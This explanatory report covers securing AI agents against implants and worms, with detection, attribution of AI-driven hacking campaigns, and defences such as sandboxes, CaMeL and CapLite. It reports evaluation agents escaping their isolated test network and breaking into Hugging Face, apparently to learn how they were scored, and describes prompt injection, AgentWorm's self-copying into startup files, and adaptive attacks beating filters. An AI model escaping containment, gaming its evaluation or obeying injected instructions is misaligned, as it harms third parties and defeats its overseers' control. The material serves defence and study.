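How the company can use the alerts depends on how much trouble a false alarm causes. Holding 15,000 messages for an automatic second check may cause little trouble. Having staff investigate each one for five minutes would take 1,250 hours, and they would probably stop reading carefully after a few hundred false alarms.

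### Combining signals and comparing users

A second signal can remove most false alarms if it rarely raises them in the same cases as the first. For example, the company could act only when an assistant handles a flagged message and then contacts an address it has never used before. Suppose this second signal appears in 90 per cent of real infections and 1 per cent of harmless cases, and that a third signal, such as a change to the assistant's settings, has the same rates. These rates are invented to show the arithmetic.

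| Signals required | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message detector only | 10 | 15,000 | 0.07% |
| Message detector and new address | 9 | 150 | 6% |
| All three | 8.1 | 1.5 | 84% |

With this approach, the company misses about two of the ten infections, which matters if one surviving copy can restart the worm. It could instead use the signals in stages, holding a message after the first alert and calling in a person only after the third.

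The calculation also assumes that the detectors' errors are independent. Two detectors that both look for copied text would probably wrongly flag many of the same replies, newsletters and legal notices. If the second detector wrongly flagged half of the first one's false alarms instead of 1 per cent, 7,500 would remain and only about one alert in 800 would be real. Combining a text filter with a record of network connections is therefore likely to help more than using two text filters.

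Comparing users provides another kind of evidence, because an event that means little on one machine may be very unlikely to happen on many at once by chance. Suppose a company has 1,000 assistants, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of contacting a particular obscure website on a given day for innocent reasons. On average, 0.1 assistants will contact it that day, and the chance that five or more will is less than one in 10 million. If the company watched a million such sites, it would see a cluster of this size by chance about once every 13 days. In practice, innocent clusters would be more common, since a link in a staff newsletter can send hundreds of assistants to the same new page in one morning.

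The way a message spreads helps distinguish a worm from a newsletter. A newsletter goes from one sender to many recipients, while a worm's recipients send the same passage on to others. Grouping alerts by passage also lets an analyst judge one text instead of hundreds of copies. Matching passages works less well if each model rephrases the worm.

Only companies that run shared services can make the widest comparisons. With Check Point's method, each victim would see ordinary visits to a chat assistant, while Microsoft or xAI could notice that hidden browser windows in many places kept sending questions about the same obscure page. GitHub can similarly see the activity of package worms across many accounts. In the AntV attack, the worm used stolen tokens to create more than 2,700 repositories, according to Shah. Hades gave its repositories names from the Greek underworld and a common description,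 so researchers could easily search for them once they knew what to look for. Providers can see such patterns only if they examine customers' activity, and many customers would not want them to read the contents.

An attacker who activates an implant at only a few organisations creates no large cluster of behaviour, but defenders may still detect the campaign from the malicious file. Everyone who installed the poisoned release has the same file, so one victim who finds it can publish its hash for the others to check their machines, including those where the implant has not yet acted. Victims can't use a shared hash to find a false memory if each assistant has written it down in its own words.

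## Working out who is responsible

A shared hash helps other victims find the same malicious file, but it does not identify who made it. Attribution is a judgement about who carried out an attack, with a stated level of confidence. How much investigators must establish depends on who needs the answer. A company mainly wants to know which accounts the intruder can still use, the police need a person they can charge, and a foreign ministry needs to know whether another government was involved.

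### From a leak to a culprit

Suppose the office worker's contact list appears for sale online. Investigators would have five questions to answer.

| Question | Useful evidence | Common difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| What failed in the assistant? | Settings, memory, a log of tool calls, a copy of the model | Several kinds of implant cause the same leak |
| Which file or message carried the attack? | The package, skill, stored record or email | The assistant may have rewritten it, or the session may be gone |
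| Who controlled the accounts and servers? | Registration and payment details, login records | Attackers use stolen accounts and rented servers |
| Which known group does the attack resemble? | Reused code and servers, choice of targets, working habits | Groups copy and share most of these |
| Did a state direct it? | Orders, payments, intercepted messages | Usually only intelligence agencies have such evidence |

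The answer to one question doesn't settle the next. Someone far from Hong Kong can rent a server there, and hackers who usually spy for a government may also steal for themselves. Doubt also accumulates. If investigators are 90 per cent sure of each answer, assuming the earlier ones are right, they are about 73 per cent sure of the first three together (0.9³) and only 59 per cent sure of all five (0.9⁵).

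Investigators took several months to trace the SolarWinds backdoor to a government. FireEye described the malware in December 2020 without blaming a country. In January 2021, US agencies said the attackers were "likely Russian in origin", and in April the White House named the Russian Foreign Intelligence Service.

### Confidence levels and accusations

Many published attributions are labelled high, moderate or low confidence, terms that US intelligence agencies use for the quality of their evidence. High confidence generally means good information from several sources. Moderate confidence means the information is credible but has gaps or lacks corroboration, and low confidence means it is fragmentary or doubtful. Even a high-confidence judgement can be wrong. Security firms use the same words without a common standard, so two firms may mean different things by "moderate".

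The number of victims reported can depend on the level of confidence required. In the ARTEX campaign against more than 200 organisations, CrowdStrike confirmed that attackers had been active inside nine, and also told reporters that about 140 were compromised. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the larger figure includes organisations where the firm had only moderate confidence that an intrusion had succeeded.

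Security firms also name groups before they know who belongs to them. To these firms, a group is often just a set of attacks that share servers, code and methods. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) is about a group the company calls Storm-0940. Microsoft uses "Storm" for groups it is still studying and gives them a permanent name later. Google's equivalent is UNC, for "uncategorised".

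Such a set can also contain the work of more than one intruder. In Microsoft's *one intrusion two cyberattackers uncovering parallel threat activity* (2026), incident responders dealing with a group called Storm-2603 found a second, unrelated intruder in the same network. The second intruder used custom backdoors and other techniques that Microsoft did not associate with Storm-2603. Investigators who assumed a single intruder would have attributed one group's tools to the other.

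Governments can draw on informants and intercepted messages that no security firm has, but they rarely publish such evidence because doing so would reveal how they got it. They also have to decide whether an accusation is worth the harm to diplomatic relations. A government may therefore know who was responsible and say nothing, or make an accusation that outsiders cannot check.

### What AI assistants add

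The first two questions are harder when the victim is an AI assistant. Matsuoka points out that several kinds of implant could explain the same leak, and that each requires different evidence to prove. If the implant is in the weights, investigators need the exact copy of the model and its history. If it is in the memory, they need to know when the assistant saved the record and what it was reading at the time. If the instruction came from a web page or email, the session transcript may be the only proof, and not every harness keeps one. Clearing the session and rebuilding the memory are sensible ways to clean an assistant, but they destroy this evidence unless someone copies it first.

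The list of suspects also depends on where the rule was. If it was in the weights, the suspects include the original developer, anyone who later altered the model, and any attacker who broke into a distributor's service. Matsuoka therefore rejects a model's country of origin as evidence of a backdoor.

One person can plant a dormant implant and another can trigger it, even if the two have never met. Investigators would have to trace them separately, and evidence against one would not prove the other's guilt. Sometimes the person who triggers the implant has done nothing wrong, like the users in the Back-Reveal experiment.

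Instructions written in plain language give investigators few clues about who wrote them. Conventional malware often contains reused functions, signs of the programmer's habits and traces of the software that built it, which investigators can compare with earlier attacks. A malicious skill may contain only a few sentences of English, and the attacker can have a language model write or translate them. If memory software summarised the instruction before saving it, investigators may be reading the assistant's wording instead of the attacker's. Attackers can also easily plant false clues, as the Mini Shai-Hulud attackers did when they signed changes with the name "claude".

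### TeamPCP and published toolkits

Neither the name TeamPCP nor Google's label for the group, UNC6780, identifies a person or a country. The group works with ransomware and extortion gangs, so the person who demands a ransom may not be the one who planted the malware.

After the source code of Mini Shai-Hulud became public in May 2026, anyone could adapt it. The four packages that got past npm's scanner in September contained an exact copy of the worm from the AntV attack, but that doesn't prove the same people published them, because anyone who had kept the file could have uploaded it. Other groups also attack the same kind of software. CrowdStrike (2026) reported that groups linked to North Korea had poisoned 131 packages for AI frameworks.

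The effect of publication is easiest to see with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the suspect did it / chance if someone else did)

Suppose investigators give a group a one in ten chance of being responsible, or odds of 1 to 9. They then find a tool that the group uses in 80 per cent of its attacks and other attackers use in 1 per cent of theirs. The tool is 80 times as common in the group's attacks, so the odds rise to 80 to 9, a probability of about 90 per cent. If the tool becomes public and other attackers start using it in 40 per cent of their attacks, the same discovery only doubles the odds, to 2 to 9, or about 18 per cent. These figures are invented, but whatever the exact numbers, a tool becomes weaker evidence when other attackers start using it.

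### ARTEX in several hands

ARTEX, a public toolkit of this kind, gives a language model tools for breaking into networks and divides the work among several agents. A Chinese security engineer with the user name Autumn-27 published it on GitHub in 2026 as a tool for security testing. Republic World's *China-Aligned Hackers Used AI Tool To Target Over 2,250 Cloud Environments Worldwide* reports that the engineer condemned its misuse in October, denied any involvement in the attacks and stopped maintaining it.

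The code was withdrawn too late to limit its spread. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, copies still circulate, including a commercial edition. Google's analysts had seen several groups, including extortion gangs, use ARTEX since late August. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

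Between late September and early October, someone used ARTEX to steal data from South Korean financial companies. CrowdStrike traced the attacks to a single internet address, where the attacker had left a folder open. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that a document in the folder led to a second server, in Hong Kong, which held the attacker's Claude Code session histories and memory files. In one session, the user asked for a security researcher's résumé that described the hacking, and supplied an age, an education and a home town in Guangdong province.

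The attacker's AI assistant had thus recorded information that a conventional hacker might never have written down. CrowdStrike concluded with moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker and likely wanted money. The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike based this on the Chinese-made tool and on prompts in Chinese. The two clues overlap, because a Chinese speaker is more likely than other attackers to choose a Chinese tool. Neither clue shows a connection with the Chinese state.

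CrowdStrike thought the personal details probably belonged to the attacker, but cautioned that they could not definitively identify anyone, according to The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China*. A man who answered a phone number from the firm's report said he knew nothing about the matter. People can easily type someone else's details into a chat. CrowdStrike calls the attacker unknown in the title of its report, *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026).

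In October, attackers stole credentials from a cloud backup service run by ConnectWise, which supplies software to IT managers. They used ARTEX to try to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' cloud environments. Microsoft attributed this to Storm-0940, a China-aligned group it had followed since 2021. Microsoft also found that the attackers' agents kept using the same range of internet addresses when they moved from ConnectWise to its customers, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026). This links the two stages but does not identify who was behind them.

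ConnectWise also said that a group aligned with the Chinese state appeared to be responsible. According to The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026), the company based this partly on intelligence from Microsoft, so its statement is only partly independent confirmation. Microsoft did not attribute the South Korean attacks or an earlier campaign against about 80 Japanese businesses to Storm-0940. In the Japanese campaign, investigators found ARTEX on six overseas servers.

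CrowdStrike attributed the campaign against more than 200 organisations to Vapor Panda, a group it links to China, and described it as separate from Storm-0940's campaign. Its evidence included transcripts from the attackers' agents, in which an operator gave instructions in Chinese. Reports that ARTEX reached at least 14 countries cover only one of this group's control servers over 11 days, so they don't show the tool's full spread. At nine organisations the attackers also installed a backdoor called BloodAlchemy. If few groups have it, it would be a better clue to the attackers' identity than ARTEX, which anyone could download.

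Investigators sometimes stop before naming a group. In the separate campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, Kaspersky found that the attackers used a Chinese internet service and had Chinese comments in their scripts. They also mostly restarted their server during business hours in the UTC+8 time zone. According to Help Net Security, Kaspersky concluded only that the operator probably spoke Chinese. UTC+8 also covers Singapore, the Philippines and western Australia, and attackers can deliberately keep another country's office hours.

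### The reports on US agencies

By late 2026, attackers had used such tools against US government agencies. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), by the US civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, states that CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure. It lists ARTEX among five frameworks that attackers were using. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* notes that CISA did not say how many incidents there were or name the agencies.

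On 4 December, The New York Times cited US officials in reporting that hackers linked to China were suspected of using ARTEX to break into systems at several agencies, including networks used by the FBI and the CIA. According to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*, the FBI had warned about ARTEX on 13 November without connecting it to these breaches or blaming China for them. Microsoft's findings about Storm-0940 do not show that the same group attacked the agencies.

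The officials may have had evidence they could not publish. But by the end of 2026, the use of ARTEX is weak evidence of who the culprit is, and nobody has published an official technical account that connects the breaches to a particular group. According to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, the Chinese embassy in Washington said that China opposes hacking and objects to the use of cybersecurity to smear it. President Trump treated spying as something both countries do. Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* reports that the extent of the breaches was unclear.

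### GTG-1002 and the AI provider's logs

When attackers use a commercial model, its provider may be best able to see what they did. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group it named GTG-1002 was using Claude Code to break into organisations around the world. The attackers told the model they worked for a cybersecurity firm and divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude AI Powered 90% of Chinese Espionage Campaign* reports that they targeted about 30 organisations and compromised a small number. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign.

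An estimate like this depends on seeing the attackers' prompts and the model's responses. A victim would see only the commands that reached its network. Over about ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation, banned the accounts and notified the organisations. The company attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

Outsiders could not check that conclusion. In *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*, Qasim (2025) reports criticism that Anthropic published a detailed account of the attack but no indicators of compromise, which are the addresses, file hashes and other traces that defenders can search for in their own records. With these, other firms could have looked for the same activity and compared it with that of groups they already knew. Beijing denied any involvement.

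A provider has reason to withhold some of this material, because publishing it can show attackers how the provider caught them, and chat logs may contain data stolen from victims. But the provider could give indicators privately to several independent investigators, who could then say whether they agreed. Even that would mainly help identify the accounts, servers and group involved. Prompts might show what the operators wanted and what language they used, but they would rarely prove who employed them.

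Anthropic used more careful wording in a later case. In September 2026, it said that a group attacking Ukrainian officials used methods consistent with those of Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the Russian hackers behind the SolarWinds hack. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that the same announcement accused Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of copying Claude's abilities through fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with those companies, which is another reason to check its accusations independently, although it does not make them false.

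### Intrusions with no outside attacker

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August report on the incident. The agents had been taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation and were supposed to be isolated. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

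During those four days, Hugging Face could study the intrusion on its own systems, but OpenAI held the records that explained it. Investigators who looked only for a hostile group would not have found one, because none existed. Investigators following the usual sequence also assume that whoever controls the accounts and servers intended the attack. OpenAI controlled the agents, but nobody had told them to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI could still be responsible for failing to contain them, which is a different accusation from hacking.

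In another case, Australia said in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health statistics portal in June.

### Alibaba Cloud's prompts to visiting agents

Sometimes the source of an instruction is fairly clear but its purpose is disputed. In early December 2026, a developer in China was using an AI agent to manage his Alibaba Cloud account through the company's official command-line tool. After about an hour, some ordinary queries began returning text addressed to the agent, with requests for information the queries did not require: the computer's login name, its public internet address, and the agent's model, tools and instructions.

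A doctored copy of the tool, or an attacker between the developer's computer and the server, could have inserted the text. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes how the developer tested both explanations. He repeated the requests with a separate program that checked the server's certificate, which was valid for Alibaba Cloud's own domain. His computer had no extra certificate that would have let someone alter the traffic unnoticed. The text also appeared when he used a different client, but only if the request carried the official tool's exact identifying string. These results pointed to Alibaba Cloud's service, though they came from one machine and another forum user could not reproduce them.

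Alibaba Cloud then confirmed that the prompts were its own. It said they were an anti-abuse measure triggered by an unusually high rate of requests, and promised to stop delivering such measures as prompts. The explanation is plausible, since a cloud provider has good reason to distinguish customers' agents from abusive ones. But the company did not explain why the developer had also received the text after a single request, though his earlier hour of heavy use may have led it to flag his account. There is no evidence that any agent sent the requested details.

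The agent could hardly tell this text from an indirect prompt injection by a criminal. A valid certificate proves which server sent a message, but not whether or why the company approved it, or whether an intruder had taken over the server.

### When a state answers for private hackers

Even if investigators identify the hackers, a government is not automatically responsible for what they did. The main rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. A state is responsible for the acts of its own agencies, including an intelligence service that exceeds its orders. It is responsible for the acts of private people if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control, or if it later adopts those acts as its own.

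The International Court of Justice set a high standard for control in 1986, in a case about US support for the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua. The court held that paying, training and equipping the rebels, and even helping to choose their targets, was not enough by itself to make the United States responsible for their violations of the law. The United States would have needed effective control over the particular operations in which the violations occurred. In 1999 a UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia proposed a looser test that required only overall control of an organised armed group, but in 2007 the International Court of Justice declined to adopt it for state responsibility.

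Labels such as "China-aligned" and "China-nexus" fall well short of this standard. Buying credentials from TeamPCP would not make a government responsible for the worm that stole them. A government probably would be responsible for an implant if one of its intelligence officers had ordered a contractor to plant it in a particular company's assistants. Agents complicate the test because an operator who receives a general order may let the software choose the victims. Lawyers would then have to decide whether the order covered those victims.

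In 1949, the International Court of Justice recognised that states have a duty not to knowingly let others use their territory to violate another state's rights. A victim state would have to show that the host state knew about the hackers and failed to act, but not that it controlled them. Governments disagree about how far this duty applies to hacking.

Investigators may need records from several countries to prove any of this. In the South Korean case, the banks' logs were in South Korea and the attacker's main server was in Hong Kong. The attacker had used models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu AI and the American company xAI. Police usually have to request such records through the other country's authorities, which can take months, and a company may delete its logs before the request arrives. China's 2021 Data Security Law also forbids companies from giving data stored in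 China to foreign police or courts without official approval. A state suspected of directing an attack may therefore control access to the evidence.

When an attacker runs an open model on a private machine, no provider has logs for investigators to request. Investigators then depend on what the victims recorded and on mistakes like the open folder in the South Korean case.

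## Limiting what an infected assistant can do

A company can limit the damage from an implant without knowing who planted it, or even that it exists. It can stop a leak by removing any one of Matsuoka's five conditions: a secret the assistant can reach, an active trigger, permission to act, a way to send the secret out, and a receiver.

Two of the five are mostly outside the company's control, because it doesn't know the trigger and the attacker chooses the receiver, but it can control the other three. The office worker's agent has to read her mail to total the invoices, so it will always have access to some secrets. But if it can write only to one internal spreadsheet, a hidden instruction in an invoice can't make it send her contact list outside the company. If she also wants to email the totals to a client, a second agent can do that without access to her mailbox. Matsuoka recommends this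 separation so that no single agent has both free access to secrets and free communication with the outside.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and advised developers to limit what a misled system can do. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes "excessive agency" in its 2025 list for language-model applications, and divides it into too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. In a separate list for agents, also from December 2025, OWASP recommends giving an agent only the autonomy its task requires.

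### Which controls block every route

Matsuoka uses cut sets to work out which controls are sufficient to prevent coordinated destruction by many agents. A cut set is a group of conditions whose removal blocks every route to the harm. It is minimal if keeping any one of those conditions would leave a route open.

All routes require the six conditions described earlier: the implant is present, it survives, its trigger arrives, the agent has permission to act, something valuable is within reach, and containment and recovery fail. Removing any one condition blocks every route. The routes differ in how they reach a large population.

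| Route | What it needs besides the six shared conditions |
|---|---|
| Poisoned release | Many installations of the release, and a trigger that reaches them |
| Poisoned shared memory or settings | Many assistants that load the false record, and a trigger that reaches them |
| Worm | Copying from agent to agent |

Defenders who cannot remove a shared condition therefore need, at a minimum, to block copying between agents and either the mass delivery of triggers or both poisoned releases and poisoned shared memory. A company that checks only releases is still exposed to false records that enter its assistants' memory later.

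Defenders could in theory disrupt an attack by removing any one of the six shared conditions, but removing three of them would require recognising something hidden. Defenders would have to find the implant, clear it from wherever it is stored, or intercept an unknown trigger. Permissions and access to valuable data are easier to control because ordinary software can enforce the limits. For example, a storage service can refuse an agent's request to delete backups, regardless of what led the model to make it. Good recovery also removes one of the conditions, but it only limits the damage and does not prevent the first deletion.

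A control on an infected assistant only works if every action passes through it. Blocking an agent's "delete file" tool achieves little if the agent can delete the same file from a command line.

### Four deployments

Matsuoka applies the analysis to four invented deployments.

| Deployment | Protections | Open routes to mass damage | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local chat-only model | No tools, credentials, network access or lasting memory | None | Misleading text, or a secret that the user passes on |
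| Isolated agent with tools | Sandbox, read-only startup settings, no outgoing traffic or contact with other agents, a saved copy to restore | None | Loss of files in a disposable workspace |
| Networked agents with shared memory | Almost none: broad tools, common credentials, editable add-ons, no separate recovery system | All three | Simultaneous destruction, then reinfection |
| Hardened network of agents | Signed releases, checks on memory writes, restricted messages, narrow permissions, protected backups and logs | None, with at least two barriers on each | One agent misbehaves without widespread damage |

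The chat-only model is safe because it can do so little, which also rules out useful tasks such as totaling invoices from a mailbox. The hardened network keeps more of the agents' usefulness, and its double barriers prevent a single mistake from reopening an attack route. But Matsuoka derived this result from the assumed protections and did not build such a network or test it against attacks.

### What stopped AgentWorm

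Zhang and colleagues built a working attack, AgentWorm, and tested defences against it. The worm spreads by getting OpenClaw agents to add its instructions to their startup files. The researchers first tried written warnings like those that OpenClaw users share, running 180 trials of each warning on four models.

Without a warning, 65 per cent of attacks succeeded. General advice to be careful lowered this to 55 per cent. Telling the agent to treat outside content as data gave 53 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. The most specific warning told the agent never to change its own files because of a message, web page or skill, but attacks still succeeded 37 per cent of the time overall and 50 per cent of the time when they used malicious skills. In the recorded runs, the warnings failed because the agent read them in the same file as the worm's instructions and gave both equal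 weight. It often followed the worm's instructions because they were concrete numbered steps.

The researchers then tested controls that work outside the model.

| Protection | Worm stored | Attacker's task ran | Worm passed on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% | 65% |
| Limits on shell commands | 75% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The limits on shell commands stopped the attacker's tasks but not the infection. OpenClaw edits files through a separate tool, so the agent could still change its startup file and pass the worm on. The zero in the last column is misleading for this control, because an attacker whose task needed no shell command could still have succeeded.

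The sandbox confined every tool to a temporary container. The agent could change a startup file there, but the change disappeared when the session ended. This result doesn't depend on how well a model resists persuasion.

Few users seem to turn these protections on. Zhang and colleagues found 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files on GitHub, and none enabled the sandbox. Only three restricted shell commands, while 51 required a login to reach the agent. A login keeps strangers from operating the agent directly, but it doesn't stop AgentWorm, which arrives in messages the agent already accepts. The sample is small and includes templates and old backups as well as 14 active deployments. People who publish their settings may also differ from other users, and some may isolate the whole agent by other means. Still, few users probably enable the sandbox, and the researchers recommend turning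 it on by default.

An agent that loses all its changes at the end of a session can't maintain a project, so users have to share some folders with its sandbox. Those folders may contain the start-up entries that package worms exploit. A sandbox with an open internet connection also does little to stop leaks. Even without one, an agent may be able to escape through a flaw in any service that the sandbox can contact. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents first had to leave their test network. Matsuoka describes how they exploited an unknown flaw in an internal server that stored software packages, and then moved through OpenAI's research systems until they found a machine with internet access.

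### Filters and attackers who adapt

Other researchers got better results from warnings. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested agents that work entirely through a command line, with malicious instructions hidden in files, settings and program output. In a set of cases where attacks often worked, stricter written instructions reduced the attacks' success rate from 58.2 to 14.3 per cent, though the harm to ordinary work varied between models. Attacks still succeeded about 44 per cent of the time against filters designed to keep chat conversations safe.

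Results like these can get much worse once attackers know the defence. Matsuoka cites a study by Nasr and colleagues, who adapted their attacks to twelve published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. More than 90 per cent of the adapted attacks succeeded against most of the defences, although the attack success rates originally reported for many of them were near zero.

Zhang and colleagues, who created AgentWorm, found the same weakness in a scanner that checks new skills for Hermes Agent. The scanner has more than 65 rules and blocked the original worm every time, but adapted versions passed without a warning. The worm succeeded in 57 per cent of the Hermes trials, compared with 91 per cent for skills in OpenClaw with the same model, though the researchers call the rates comparable. Hermes's design made the attack harder even though the scanner failed.

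Filters still help against attackers who reuse old text, but a company should not give an agent dangerous permissions on the assumption that a filter will catch every attack.

### Settings, credentials and approvals

Making startup files read-only would have stopped AgentWorm from storing itself there. Zha and Wang propose a defence that also covers memory and task lists, which an agent has to be able to edit. It locks the files that the harness loads automatically and keeps free-form summaries out of trusted memory. An agent that has read outside content loses some of its riskier powers. If untrusted content gets into a stored file, the harness won't later show that file to a model that can take risky actions. They report that the defence blocked all the attacks they had demonstrated and left ordinary work intact. The restrictions can still be inconvenient. For example, an agent that has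 just read a supplier's web page may need approval to send the supplier an order.

Narrow credentials limit what a hijacked agent can reach, and short-lived ones limit how long a thief can use them. At Grafana Labs, a credential stolen on 11 May still worked on 14 May, which a one-hour expiry would have prevented. But the TanStack attackers used a short-lived token within minutes, so expiry doesn't protect against malware that acts immediately. Setting up a separate credential for each task also takes work, and an agent may stop halfway through a long job when its credential expires.

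Some actions need approval from something other than the model. Matsuoka recommends a broker, a program between the model and its tools that checks each action against fixed rules on recipients, destinations and amounts. The agent must not be able to change the rules, and nobody should be able to skip them. An approval screen does not protect the user if malware can switch it off. The malware in the 2025 Nx attack tried to get around approval by starting coding agents in documented modes that didn't ask for permission.

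Human approval is slow, and people tire of it. Zhang and colleagues found an OpenClaw user who spent 20 to 30 minutes a day approving actions and then went back to an older version. OpenClaw also offered permanent approvals, but because of a bug, permanently approving one harmless command approved the entire command shell. It makes more sense to let fixed rules handle routine actions and ask a person about payments, mass deletions and messages to new recipients. The person also needs to see each message's recipients and content before approving it.

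Limits on outgoing traffic can stop a leak even after the other controls have failed. The strictest limit lets an agent contact only approved addresses. This would stop it from sending data directly to an attacker's server, but it makes web research difficult, and attackers have used approved services to carry stolen data. The broker should therefore check which account receives the data as well as which website. Matsuoka also suggests looking for long encoded strings in web addresses, though a secret hidden in the wording of an ordinary report would pass this check.

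### Designs that separate instructions from data

The invoice attack works because the same model reads the invoice and decides what to do next. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, divides these jobs between two models. Suppose the worker asks her assistant to email last month's invoice total to her manager. The planning model sees only her request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that searches her mail, extracts the amounts, adds them and sends the total to the manager. A second model reads the invoices but cannot use any tools. If an invoice contains an instruction to forward her contacts, the second model might return a wrong amount, but the program has no step for forwarding contacts.

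The attacker might still misuse a step in the program, for example by changing the manager's address if the program looks it up in a document. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension of CaMeL, the original design therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a fixed policy checks the labels and allows or refuses the call. It could refuse a call that would send private data to an address from an untrusted document.

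According to Matsuoka, CaMeL kept its security guarantee while completing 67 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test set covering office work, messaging, banking and travel. Results depend heavily on the model, because the planning model has to write a working program without seeing the data. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) compared several designs on 15 open models, 13 of them small enough to run locally.

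| Design | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Average text processed per task (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 35.7% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 | 17,100 |

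Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT have the agent's own model write the rules or plan that software then enforces. When a small model writes a bad rule, the software enforces it anyway and may let an attack through. CaMeL usually fails more safely, because a faulty program often doesn't run. With one model, this happened in 68 per cent of cases.

CapLite, the researchers' own design, enforces security rules with ordinary software instead of relying on the model. Before it reads any outside data, the model must list the actions that would change something. The software then allows an action only if the recipient, amount or destination appears exactly in the user's request. The zero in the table is more convincing than a zero from a filter because an attacker cannot get round this rule by rewording a message. Two further attacks aimed at CapLite's design also failed, in a total of 272 trials.

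However, CapLite completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agents when there was no attack. If the worker asks it to pay the amount stated on an invoice, CapLite has to ask her, because the amount isn't in her request. Such questions counted as failures in the tests, so the results somewhat understate CapLite's usefulness to a person who is there to answer. CapLite also doesn't control the wording of a message, so a hidden instruction could still affect what the agent writes to a legitimate recipient.

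Both designs mainly defend against hostile content, which is only one way to infect an assistant. They treat tool descriptions as trusted, so they do not protect against a poisoned MCP server. A planning model with a backdoor in its weights could write a harmful plan itself, and only the fixed checks could stop it. Such checks are also easier to write for tools with clear fields, such as "recipient" and "amount", than for a command line, where one command can both read a file and send it away. A coding agent may do everything through a command line.

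### When one protected agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinator asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then asked a third agent to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had hidden an instruction in the database. The first two agents kept to their plans, but the coordinator put the summary into its request to the third. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user, so the agent emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

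The researchers fixed this by giving agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The receiving agent's planning model gets only the instructions, and the software keeps text from any tool out of the instruction channel. They tested five models, with 949 attacks on each version of the system.

| Protection | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL on each agent | 0.2% |
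| CaMeL with separate channels | 0.0% |

Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, account for most of the 12.9 per cent. Even without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, so these tests can't show how much the design would help it against stronger ones. Peters-Gill and colleagues turned off CaMeL's policies on data, so their figures measure whether separating planning from data prevents attacks, not how well the complete design protects private information.

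The defenses reduced usefulness less for stronger models. In a separate set of professional tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the share completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Adding separate channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two. If this trend continues, the designs will become more practical, but for now a company would notice the drop in completed tasks.

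### Pinned versions and waiting periods

Restrictions on the agent don't help if a poisoned package runs outside them during installation. Developers can pin their software by listing the exact version and hash of every package, including the ones that other packages bring in. The installer then rejects anything not on the list, so it cannot automatically install a new malicious release. This protection fails if the agent can update the list by itself.

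Matsuoka would extend pinning to the model, its adapters, the harness, skills, tool descriptions and approved memory, and treat any change as a new release that needs checking. Pinning the weights alone is not enough, because a model often comes with a template that arranges the text it receives, which someone could change without touching the weights.

Pinned software still needs updates, and companies can wait a few days before accepting them. The package managers pnpm and Yarn added settings for this in 2025. A three-day wait would have given defenders time to act against the malicious Tensorlake, TanStack and Cursor releases, all of which came to light within half a day. It would not have helped against the SolarWinds attack, in which customers received infected updates for months before anyone found the backdoor.

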